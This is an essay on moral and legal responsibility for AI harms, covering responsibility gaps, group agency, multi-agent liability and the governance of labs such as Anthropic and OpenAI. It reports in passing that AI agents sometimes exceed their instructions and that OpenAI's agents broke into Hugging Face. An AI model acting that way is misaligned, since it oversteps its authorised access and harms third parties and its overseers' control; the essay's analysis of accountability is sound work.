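In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) ask who is accountable for the fact that nobody is responsible for a harm. Suppose 15 kilograms of a pollutant will kill the fish in a river, and factories A and B each have 20 kilograms of it. A decides first whether to dump its waste, and B decides knowing what A did. If A doesn't dump its waste and B does, B is responsible for the dead fish. If A dumps, neither factory is responsible, because A could not have guaranteed that the fish would live when B might have dumped too, and B could not have saved them after A dumped.

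But A could have guaranteed no gap. If it had held back, either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible for their death. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A *second-order responsible*. If nobody is second-order responsible either, someone may be third-order responsible for that, and so on. They prove that if *n* agents act once each in a fixed order, and some combination of their actions would have avoided the harm, then somebody is always responsible at some order up to *n*. Deciding whether orders up to *d* are enough to close every gap is Π₂*d*₊₁-complete, so the problem gets harder as *d* increases.

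The five-person board shows how this works and where it goes wrong. Suppose the members vote aloud in turn and all say yes.

- To block the release for certain, a member would have needed two earlier noes. There were none, so nobody is responsible in the ordinary sense.
- With one earlier no, a member could have added a second. The release would then have failed, or a later member would have had the power to block it and declined to use it. There was no earlier no, so nobody is second-order responsible.
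- Each of the first three members could have cast the first no while the result was still open. All three are third-order responsible.

The last two members spoke after the release already had its majority, so they are not responsible at any order. Yet all five knew the same things and gave the same answer, and it is hard to believe that the order in which they spoke decides which of them deserves blame. Jiang and Naumov present higher-order responsibility as a way to pick out an individual where blaming a group would spread the responsibility. It picks out one person in their factory examples, but three people here.

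Second-order responsibility is more convincing when someone has the job of assigning work. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a conference never reviews a paper because its chair did not assign a reviewer. No reviewer failed to do anything, but the chair is responsible for the fact that nobody was responsible for the missing review. A manager who assigns nobody to a safety check is responsible in the same way, and this familiar kind of fault deserves ordinary blame.

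### The price of always having someone responsible

A lab could instead try to design its procedures so that no gap can arise. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) show that this requires concentrating power. They consider yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has happened so far, and require that some agent be responsible whichever answer results. They prove that a procedure achieves this if and only if it is what they call an *elected dictatorship*, meaning that however it unfolds, somebody at some point has the power to settle the matter either way.

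In their university example, a dean can either decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member is ever responsible for the result, but the dean always is, because she could have made the decision. So a dean can't avoid responsibility for an unpopular decision by delegating it, at least on this definition.

Avoiding overlapping responsibility has a similar drawback. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) consider agents who act in turn and know what the others have done. If a procedure never makes two of them responsible for the same outcome, it must be an elected dictatorship. If there are only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start. The American system for passing laws allows such overlap. If the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto,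 both are responsible for the bill's failure, since either could have made it law.

A lab does not have to give up this much if it mainly wants someone to answer for harmful releases and cares less about refusals. Suppose its five board members vote by secret ballot, and a safety officer can then veto a release but cannot order one. The officer could have stopped any release that goes ahead, while no single board member could have been sure of stopping it. So the officer alone is responsible for every release, but cannot release anything against the board's wishes.

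This is a good way to make sure somebody has to answer for a decision, but a poor way to work out who deserves blame. Even without the veto, five reckless board members would escape responsibility under this test, because none of them could have been sure of stopping the release. The test also leaves out motives, and its basic form assumes that everyone knows what has happened. Naumov and Tao address the second problem by requiring, where information is incomplete, that the person also knew how to prevent the outcome. If Bob draws the wrong straw without knowing which is which, nobody would blame him, even though drawing a different one would have avoided the outcome.

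### Machines that nobody could predict

In the cases so far, people made every decision, even if none of them intended the result. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a new kind of responsibility gap. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator answers for what a machine does, because they know how it will behave. But a machine that learns from experience may change after it leaves the factory, and its manufacturer is then "in principle not capable of predicting" what it will do. Matthias concluded that we cannot fairly hold the manufacturer responsible, so society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

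One of his examples is a system that learns to recognise lung cancer in images of tissue. Its designers take great care to keep it from missing a cancer, but less care to keep it from reporting one that isn't there. A healthy patient may suffer greatly from a false diagnosis, but no programmer wrote the rule that produced the diagnosis.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it is to blame its designers or the officer who sent it out, because they do not control what it does. We cannot hold the machine responsible either, because we cannot punish it. The army is left to either blame the officer unfairly or blame nobody, which is unfair to the people the weapon kills. Sparrow wanted to prohibit some of these weapons partly for this reason.

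Many philosophers deny that there is a gap here. Peter Königs calls it a "philosophical mirage", since the harm comes from developers or users who were reckless or malicious. Daniel Tigard argues that blame is only one part of holding people responsible, and that some apparent gaps close once we can demand reasons and explanations from someone. John Danaher accepts that gaps exist but thinks some are good, because when every choice will hurt somebody, it may be kinder to let a machine choose than to make a person live with the decision.

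The dispute depends on whether developers must be able to predict the particular harm or only that some harm of that kind will occur. The makers of the cancer system cannot predict which healthy patient it will misdiagnose, but they know that it will misdiagnose some, because they chose to guard less carefully against that error. Similarly, someone who lets an aggressive dog run loose in a park is not excused by being unable to predict whom it will bite. List likewise says that unpredictability alone does not absolve manufacturers and operators. A developer that knows its AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions is in the dog owner's position, and California alleges in its suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack that the attack was foreseeable in this sense.

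This leaves a smaller gap than the one Matthias described. It includes harms of a kind nobody had reason to expect, and harms that remain after the developer has taken every reasonable precaution. The second group is hard to remove, because a system can be worth using even though it will occasionally hurt someone. But people accept similar risks from medicines and aircraft, and when a careful manufacturer's product injures somebody, many would call it an accident and say the victim should be compensated. So it is not obvious that anyone deserves blame in such cases, even though the machine made a choice that would have been wrong if a person had made it.

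### List's argument from companies to AI

List thinks such gaps are possible and that the theory of group agency shows how to deal with them. Companies and AI systems are both non-human intentional agents, and both can do things that no human did. He even calls group agents a special case of artificial intelligence, with people and procedures as the hardware instead of electronics.

On his view, people can share responsibility for what an AI system does only if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it, and their share of the blame may not match the harm. He compares designers to parents, who do much to shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

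If a company can be a moral agent without being human, List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not. It would have to meet the same conditions of moral judgement, information and control, and early AI systems did not come close to meeting them. Engineers could try to build moral judgement into a system by programming it with moral rules or by training it on many examples of good decisions. Rules are easier to check in advance, but nobody has written a complete set of them. Training may capture human judgement better, but the result is harder to verify.

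List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if arrangements ensure that the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible for what the systems do. So a system has to be a moral agent, or somebody has to accept full responsibility for it in advance. The responsible party may also need money or insurance to pay for any damage. He also supports Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal to equip AI systems with an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct how a system reached its decision.

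### Objections to the proposal

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, Da Silva thinks that requiring moral agency is too demanding. Doctors often misdiagnose patients and sometimes injure them. An AI system might do much better even if it could not make moral judgements, and banning it would then lead to more deaths. Regulators can test such a system and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous. This is a good reason not to require moral agency, but List's proposal does not require it and would allow the system as long as someone had accepted liability.

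Da Silva also objects to closing the gap by choosing somebody and declaring them fully responsible. This seems odd when the gap arose because nobody was fully responsible. Strict liability already does this in the food industry, but the damage from an autonomous weapon could be far greater. A no-fault insurance scheme could compensate the victims without making anyone liable for a harm they do not deserve to answer for.

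Part of this objection depends on equating liability with blame. A developer that sells the system for profit can include the cost of strict liability in its price. An insurance scheme is a reasonable alternative, but somebody has to fund it. If every developer pays the same premium, a careless one gains nothing by becoming more careful, so premiums would need to vary with the risk.

Da Silva is more persuasive about whom to choose. A company consists of its members, and its directors have agreed to take on certain legal duties. Nobody has the same relation to an AI system. A programmer may lose contact with a medical tool once it is on sale, and the hospital that buys it may not notice how it changes as it learns. The most plausible candidate is the company that developed it. But Da Silva argues that we are then only applying ordinary rules about companies, and the comparison between companies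 and AI adds nothing to the argument. This criticism of the reasoning seems right, but a developer can still be the best party to charge even if no theory of AI agency is needed to show it.

### Does the comparison hold?

Bhargava and Velasquez reject the comparison between companies and AI agents because a company consists of people and acts through them, while an AI agent does neither. They imagine a racist programmer who writes an AI system for approving mortgages and later abandons his racist beliefs, but the system goes on discriminating. They argue that if all the members of a racist organisation changed their minds, the organisation would change too, because the members would start to remove its racist policies. This is too optimistic, since an organisation can keep a policy long after its members have stopped believing in it, but they can at least notice the policy and repeal it.

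They then argue that companies are a poor model because corporate responsibility has problems of its own. If the people who carried out a company's bad act are to blame for it, they say, the company has an excuse, because it could only do what its members made it do, like someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist has taken over. This comparison is weak because the neuroscientist interferes with a mind that would otherwise work on its own, whereas a company can decide things only through its members. When members follow the company's procedures, they are making its decisions rather than interfering from outside.

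Their argument is better when no member is to blame. Suppose somebody has sprayed "ugly" on a Mondrian in a museum, and the police cannot find the culprit. It would be absurd to blame a particular visitor just because she is a moral agent and was in the building. Likewise, if nobody at an oil company is to blame for a spill, it doesn't follow that the company is. Even a company that wanted the spill might have had nothing to do with it, since a foreign government might have planted a saboteur among its staff.

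Bhargava and Velasquez are right that when no individual is to blame for a harm, that alone is not evidence that a company or an AI system is guilty. Defenders of corporate responsibility should accept this. On List's account of control, a company is to blame only if its own decisions also made the difference to whether the harm happened. An oil company therefore has an excuse if a saboteur could have caused a spill however well it ran its rigs.

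Another difference is where an agent's aims come from. Courtenage (2023) argues in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that designers fix the beliefs and desires behind a machine's choices. This makes the machine like a person who has been secretly manipulated, and we usually excuse such people. People design companies too, but a company's human members can still make free choices, so Courtenage thinks a company can be responsible where a machine cannot. He allows an exception for machines designed generally enough to have sufficient freedom. It is hard to say how much is enough, since humans also get many of their aims from their upbringing.

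Given these arguments, List can conclude only that companies may show a moral agent doesn't need a human body. Whether a given AI system is a moral agent still depends on what that system can do. Bhargava and Velasquez's main contrast is also weaker than it was in 2019, because it applies to a single AI agent but not to a system of many AI agents, which does consist of agents and act through them.

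Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, doubts that AI creates a separate kind of responsibility gap. If we look for responsible individuals, he argues, the gap is the old problem of many hands. If we stop looking for individuals, we have to accept that collectives can be responsible. His argument fits most commercial AI systems, since thousands of people may have helped to build, test and sell one. It fits less well if one person trains a system alone at home, takes sensible precautions, and the system still does harm she could not have foreseen, because there is nobody else to share the blame. Such cases are rare among the systems that can do the most damage, so his argument may be nearly right in practice even if it fails in principle.

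### Groups of people and machines

Many organisations will have both human and AI members. Storrs-Fox's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* starts with a scandal in Britain's National Health Service, which gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite knowing the risk. Many people made mistakes, but each may have played a small part, and Storrs-Fox thinks only the group was fully to blame. He then asks what would happen if AI agents filled many of those jobs.

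Storrs-Fox assumes that AI systems, at least for now, cannot grasp moral matters. A group of human beings can grasp them through its members, and adding machines to the group does not by itself remove this ability. But he argues that a group deserves blame for a particular act only if it could apply its moral understanding to that act. A mixed group can do so only if human beings play an appropriate role in bringing the act about.

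Suppose a company's AI agents choose suppliers, negotiate prices and sign contracts, while its human staff work on advertising. If the agents buy from a factory that uses forced labour, the company has people who understand why this is wrong, but none of them can apply that understanding to the purchase. On Storrs-Fox's view, the company might not be to blame. The company could be to blame if a human buyer had to approve each new supplier and could see how the factory treated its workers. Having a person sign the contract would not be enough if she saw only the price.

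Blaming the human staff as a smaller group would not help. Storrs-Fox compares them with a company's left-handed employees, who do not form a group agent because they have no goals and make no decisions apart from the company's. The mixed group may be the only group that can be blamed. He therefore suggests that, as far as possible, AI agents should act only as members of mixed groups with people in the right places.

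His view seems to give companies a reason to do the opposite and remove people from their riskiest decisions to avoid blame. But somebody would have to decide to remove them, and that person could foresee that nobody would check the suppliers for forced labour. That person's responsibility is second-order, much like that of the chair who never assigns a reviewer. The company can therefore be to blame for arranging its purchasing in this way, even if it is not to blame for the purchase itself.

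### "The algorithm did it"

Companies may also find it easier to blame AI systems if people come to see those systems as agents that make their own choices. In 2017, a European Parliament report recommended exploring a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make the robots responsible for repairing any damage they caused. Unless a robot had money or insurance, its victims might get nothing, while the company that sold it kept the profits. Punishing the robot would not achieve much either. Bhargava and Velasquez compare holding a self-driving car responsible for a death to shooting arrows into the sky after a tornado.

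List shares the concern, although he argues that AI systems could be responsible. He does not want anyone to escape liability by giving a risky decision to a machine and then saying "the algorithm did it". His theory does not imply that they should, just as a company's guilt does not excuse its managers. But the theory may still help a company's lawyers, who only need a jury to feel that the machine was the real culprit.

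A legislature can remove this defence without settling whether AI systems are agents. California did so with AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Srinivasan, a law student writing that year, explains that the law prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A victim may still have to prove that the defendant did something wrong.

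### Agents from several firms

Srinivasan's main concern is that such laws assume a single AI system with a known developer. Increasingly, one AI agent receives a request, divides it into parts and passes them to agents that other companies built. Often no human chose that combination of agents.

Suppose a hotel asks an agent from company X to reduce its electricity bill. X's agent finds an agent from company Y that works out which equipment the hotel can switch off. Y's agent lists the cold store, adds a comment that it can safely go without power for an hour, and calls an agent from company Z to control the switches. Z's agent reads the list but not the comments, and leaves the cold store off all night. The next day, the hotel's guests get food poisoning, even though each agent did what its developer had designed it to do.

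Srinivasan describes why three legal doctrines are hard to apply to cases like this. Under the rules on component parts, a court can treat the company that assembled a product differently from those that supplied its parts. But X never chose Y's or Z's agent as a part, since X's agent found Y's while running, and Y's agent brought in Z's. Under *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that makes employers liable for their employees' acts, a court looks for someone who authorised the act. The hotel authorised X's agent to save electricity, but it may not know that Z's agent exists. A court could also treat all three companies as joint wrongdoers and divide the damages between them. To do this fairly, it would need to know what each agent contributed, and most systems do not record what passes between agents.

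AB 316 doesn't resolve this, because each company can blame another company's AI instead of its own. Srinivasan finds a similar weakness in the European Union's AI Act, which divides duties between the providers of AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. When agents use one another's tools, responsibility spreads across several companies, and none of them can see the whole chain.

She proposes that the law require a record of every handoff between agents, including the instructions, the output and each agent's developer. The law would also require a standard way of identifying agents so that investigators can trace them to their developers. Legislators would have to decide who pays. They could make each company liable for the full amount, divide the damages according to fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer shows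 otherwise.

The records are worth having under any of these rules, because without them nobody could find out where the hotel's time limit was lost. Dividing damages by fault depends on them most, and it would work badly here because it is unclear that any company was at fault. An advantage of the presumption against X is that everyone knows in advance whom to sue. X is also well placed to reduce the risk, because it can stop its agent from working with others that do not keep records or pass on warnings. If X were a small company that could not pay, it would need insurance, or the guests would need to be able to recover the full amount from Y or Z.

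## Whether an AI lab meets the conditions for moral agency

A court can make a developer pay for what its AI agents did without deciding whether the developer is a moral agent, but anyone who wants to blame the developer has to answer that question. On List and Pettit's account, the answer depends on whether the company faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A lab deciding whether to release a model that could help hackers plainly faces such a choice, and it usually has better evidence than anybody else because it runs the tests. It is less clear whether moral reasons can reach the people who decide, or whether competition leaves them free to act on those reasons.

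### Who can stop a model

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A director who opposes a profitable release because it would endanger strangers is therefore doing her job. But under Delaware law only stockholders can sue over this duty, so those strangers cannot enforce it. The law also sets no minimum weight for anyone's interests.

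The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors on Anthropic's board, and a general shareholder vote elects the other three (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. In October they were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat was empty. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

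The trust has only indirect power over any one model. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a right to advance notice of certain key board actions, but trustees who object to a release have to persuade the directors or replace them. A vacancy can also deprive the trust's directors of their majority. In early October, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, leaving three directors from the trust and three others. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by a LessWrong writer called loops, the chief executive could break a tie under the charter then in force.

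OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and a non-profit foundation appoints its board. When it restructured in October 2025, OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that, on safety and security questions, its directors would consider only its mission, which is to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity. It also kept a safety committee under the foundation with authority to halt a release. On paper, this structure gives moral reasons a better way to influence decisions than Anthropic's does, because OpenAI's directors are not allowed to trade safety against stockholders' returns.

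OpenAI's history is a reason not to rely too much on a lab's formal rules. In November 2023, its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. On French's theory, the dismissal was OpenAI's own act, since the authorised body made the decision under the company's rules. But a board that cannot enforce such a decision has little control. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, so the episode did not test whether the board could halt a dangerous model, but it is hard to be confident that it could have done so if the staff wanted to go ahead.

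Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation with no public-benefit duty. Under DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, findings of dangerous capabilities go to internal councils, which answer to the company's executives. Alphabet's directors could still stop a model on moral grounds, because American law gives them wide latitude to turn down a profit. But no outside trust or foundation can replace executives who ignore the councils.

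### The delay of November 2026

A formal way to raise moral reasons matters little if a company chooses profit whenever the two conflict. The best recent case is Anthropic's delay in training a model. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights. No incident had prompted the delay. Ortutay (2026) quotes him as wanting "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

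Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. As an experiment, it would also not use any new frontier model for research on improving capabilities during the first 14 days after training.

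A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, indicates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the inadequacy of 14 days nearly left him speechless.

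These estimates are a fair reply to anyone who thinks the delay made the world much safer. They are less relevant to whether Anthropic holds safety as a value, because they measure what the delay achieves and not what Anthropic gave up for it, which could be a lot even if the delay does little good. Anthropic also wanted the six weeks for work on security and alignment, and a forecast of when capabilities arrive does not measure progress on either.

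It is hard to work out what Anthropic gave up. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments, mostly for computing, fall due in the year after September 2026, and delaying a training run does not postpone those bills. But the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares. At that morning's prices, each gained roughly $1.5 billion on paper, although they have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. The rise shows that restraint can be good business, but it does not show what Amodei's motive was, because he could not have known how investors would react.

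### Why one costly act settles so little

In the earlier inequality, a lab may delay a risky step because of its own share of the harm, its concern for others, or the expected penalty. Damage to its reputation would count as part of its own share, and fear of regulation as part of the penalty. Outsiders who see only the delay cannot tell which of the three was large.

Different motives lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. The table shows what three imaginary labs, each with only one motive, would choose when holding back is costly.

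| Who will know, and what may follow | Lab that cares about the harm | Lab that cares about its reputation | Lab that fears regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public will know, and a new law is likely | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back |
| The public will know, but no law is likely | Holds back | Holds back | Goes ahead |
| Only a regulator will know | Holds back | Goes ahead | Holds back |
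| Nobody outside will know | Holds back | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

Anthropic's delay, which all three imaginary labs would also have chosen, belongs in the first row. Amodei announced it when critics were calling Anthropic unsafe, and the essay announcing it, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also proposed new legislation for AI companies.

The last row would be the most informative, but outsiders cannot observe it at the time. They may learn about it later from a former employee or from internal records that come out in a lawsuit. An outside evaluator with an employee's access could also provide evidence. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators whatever its competitors did. They would greatly improve the evidence, but the lab would know it was being watched once they arrived, so the most useful thing they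 find might be the minutes of meetings held before then.

Even a secret sacrifice would not be enough on its own, because it might have been small or a single manager's whim. A convincing pattern would include several decisions, some involving large sacrifices, made in front of different audiences or none. Records would show that people raised harm to others as a reason and that it decided the matter. The pattern would also have to continue after a change of managers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked for something similar when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

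TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that Anthropic had rejected an arrangement with the US military that OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept. The letter's signatories alleged that officials were pressing AI companies to abandon certain ethical boundaries. A lab that only feared the government would be unlikely to defy it, so the refusal counts against fear as Anthropic's sole motive. But Anthropic could also have refused for the sake of its reputation. An analysis published by Fudan University interprets the company's limits on military use as part of a strategy to build a reputation for responsibility and strengthen its market position.

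Amodei's account of Anthropic's strategy makes the two motives even harder to separate. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a lab behaves responsibly and market-like forces push its competitors to do the same. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If the strategy works, responsible conduct also helps Anthropic commercially, and the more it helps, the less anyone can infer from that conduct about Anthropic's conscience. This isn't an objection to the strategy, because mixed motives can still deserve credit.

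Amodei also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In its filing, the company says it chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. This choice cost it sales, but a company with too few chips might have made the same choice for ordinary business reasons. Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes does not. That behavior fits both a moral agent that gives other people's interests limited weight and a selfish company that sometimes happens to profit from restraint.

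There is better evidence that labs have control over what they do. Labs often argue that competition leaves them no choice, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says each lab has reason to race even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. But Anthropic put off a training run without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026), and it remained one of the leading labs. Competition therefore makes restraint difficult rather than impossible, and this difficulty no more excuses a lab than the price of safety measures excused the chemical company Acme. However, one lab's restraint may not change when the industry reaches a dangerous capability, so a lab is more clearly to blame for what its own models do than for the race.

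### What the staff think

In July 2026, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. It eventually had 1,386 signatories. Amodei was one of them, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

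This resembles the release board only loosely. In both cases the members seem to want one thing while the group does another, here on a much larger scale. But the signatories do not ask any employer to slow down by itself, and they describe each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to. Someone who wants to slow down only if everyone else does can consistently sign the statement and keep working at full speed. The gap between what signatories want and what labs do therefore comes mainly from competition between labs, not from how any one lab combines its members' views.

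Signatures from staff, even very senior staff, also don't represent the company's position. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both later endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic then cited the letter in a blog post and promised to say more about how it would contribute, and in September Amodei committed the company to outside evaluators. This is roughly what one would expect if the moral views of a lab's members could influence its policy. However, in his essay Amodei gave other reasons for slowing down, namely that AI progress had accelerated since the summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

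Some employees decided that staying was no use. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, September). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, October 2026). The two-week pause somewhat supports this reply, but it came after a serious incident, when even a purely selfish company would have had good reason to pause.

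A resignation of this kind can mean that a warning never reached anyone who could act on it, or that it reached them and they disagreed. Only the first would count against the lab's capacity for moral judgement. A moral agent can hear a good argument and reject it, and is to blame if it was wrong to do so. Coxon's charge that the labs act irresponsibly presupposes that they could do otherwise. Robinson's complaint is potentially more damaging, because if the culture around safety reports is broken, the reports may not influence decisions. Finding out whether they do would require knowing what happened to particular warnings inside OpenAI.

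On 8 October 2026, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging safety-minded staff to leave. If many did, their departure would test whether the labs have values of their own or only those of their staff, since a commitment built into a lab's procedures should survive. But procedures need people to apply them. A review committee whose members see no point in it will approve almost anything, so even a lab with good rules could lose much of its moral judgement if these staff left.

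Employees who consider their lab's work reckless have reason to leave because their skills speed up that work and their presence makes the lab look more careful than it is. They also have reason to stay, partly because somebody has to raise objections inside. If Amodei is right that labs compete for recruits who care about safety, employees can also put pressure on a lab by threatening to leave, though each can carry out the threat only once. Whether an employee should stay probably depends on the job. Someone who can block a release has more reason to stay than someone who only makes training faster.

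### Seven founders and one share

If one founder controls a lab, the lab's values may just be the founder's, as seems to have been the case at Masterpiece Cakeshop. Among AI developers, this worry applies most clearly to xAI. It belongs to SpaceX, whose recent share sale concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

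At Anthropic, by contrast, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. A majority of the seven decides how to vote it, so four people can choose the three directors whom the trust does not elect. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the arrangement.

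So no single founder can dictate to Anthropic through this share. But the seven are close-knit and left OpenAI together in 2020, and if they nearly always agree, the vote among them is a formality. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Public shareholders have little say, and Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

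A lab controlled by its founders can still have values of its own if the company they have shaped can come to restrain them. Amodei announced the November delay in the first person on his own website, which makes it look like one man's decision. Whether the announced standard is Anthropic's or only his depends on whether the board, the trust or the security team could hold him to it if he changed his mind in January.

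### Giving up the capacity to judge

A lab can remove what it builds into its structure. According to loops, the charter in force before the share sale allowed the trust's special share to become ordinary stock if the trustees and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. The trust agreement, which may contain other ways to dissolve the trust, was not public. A chief executive can make other changes without a vote, such as dissolving a review team, or letting it keep meeting but no longer reading its reports.

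A lab should not be able to escape blame by destroying its own capacity for judgement. The law has long faced a similar problem with drunk drivers. A drunk driver may be unable to judge the road, but he was sober when he decided to drink, and he could foresee then that he might drive. Similarly, a lab that abolishes its safety review is a moral agent when it does so, and it is to blame for the harm it could then foresee. Its directors are also to blame for their own part. If the lab has lost its capacity for judgement, it may not deserve further blame for each later decision, but it still has a duty to restore the review.

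A lab could also lose this capacity without anyone choosing to give it up. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. A lab that did so would also become the kind of mixed group that worries Storrs-Fox, with no people in the right positions. Even if it employed many good people and had designed its trust well, it might then be to blame only for having let AI take over its most important decisions, which it can still prevent.

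## What self-regulation assumes and how it has performed

*Self-regulation* means that companies write and police their own rules, without binding enforcement from outside. Most of AI labs' safety promises are of this kind. For example, a lab can adopt a rule that people must keep control of its most important decisions, but usually nobody except the lab will enforce it.

A voluntary rule is easy to keep at first. A lab that promises not to release a dangerous model gives up nothing until it has built one. Whether it keeps the promise at that point depends on why it had been keeping it.

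A lab whose own values support a rule will make large sacrifices to keep it, even where nobody is watching, though it may still give way if the sacrifice is too great. A lab that mainly wants to protect its reputation will keep only the parts of the rule that outsiders can see. It will also drop a promise more easily once its rivals have dropped theirs, because its critics can no longer point to a lab that does better.

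A lab that fears legislation will keep its promise while legislators are paying attention and relax when they lose interest. If legislators decide that a voluntary scheme makes a law unnecessary, the threat that made companies comply disappears.

### When a rival will go ahead anyway

Competition can stop even a lab with good values from keeping its promise. In the earlier example, a lab stood to gain $10 million from a risky step that would cause $40 million in expected harm, a tenth of it to the lab. The lab would hold back without any penalty if it weighed harm to others at least one sixth as heavily as its own gains and losses.

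Now suppose a rival is about to take the same step. Most of the harm will happen whatever the lab does, so its own step may add only 8 million. The lab bears 0.8 million of this and other people bear 7.2 million. To hold back, it has to give harm to others a weight of at least

*m* = (10 − 0.8) / 7.2 ≈ 1.28

So even a lab with full concern for others (a weight of 1) goes ahead, because its step earns $10 million and adds $8 million in harm. The table shows the cost that the lab counts against this gain, in millions of dollars.

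| Weight on harm to others (*m*) | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4: lab goes ahead | 0.8: lab goes ahead |
| 1/2 | 22: lab holds back | 4.4: lab goes ahead |
| 1 | 40: lab holds back | 8: lab goes ahead |
| 1.5 | 58: lab holds back | 11.6: lab holds back |

Any lab with a weight between 1/6 and 1.28 does whatever its rival does. Two such labs can stop without fines, but only if each is sure the other will stop too. A selfish lab goes ahead whatever its rival does. Deterring it takes an expected penalty of $9.2 million if its rival goes ahead and $6 million if its rival doesn't.

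The calculation assumes that the rival is certain to go ahead. If the probability is *q*, the lab's step adds 40 − 32*q* million on average. A lab with full concern for others should hold back unless it is at least 94% sure that its rival will go ahead, and a lab with a weight of one half should hold back unless it is at least 68% sure. Labs are poor judges of this probability because a high estimate lets them go ahead and profit. A launch may also make the rival hurry, in which case the lab adds more than 8 million.

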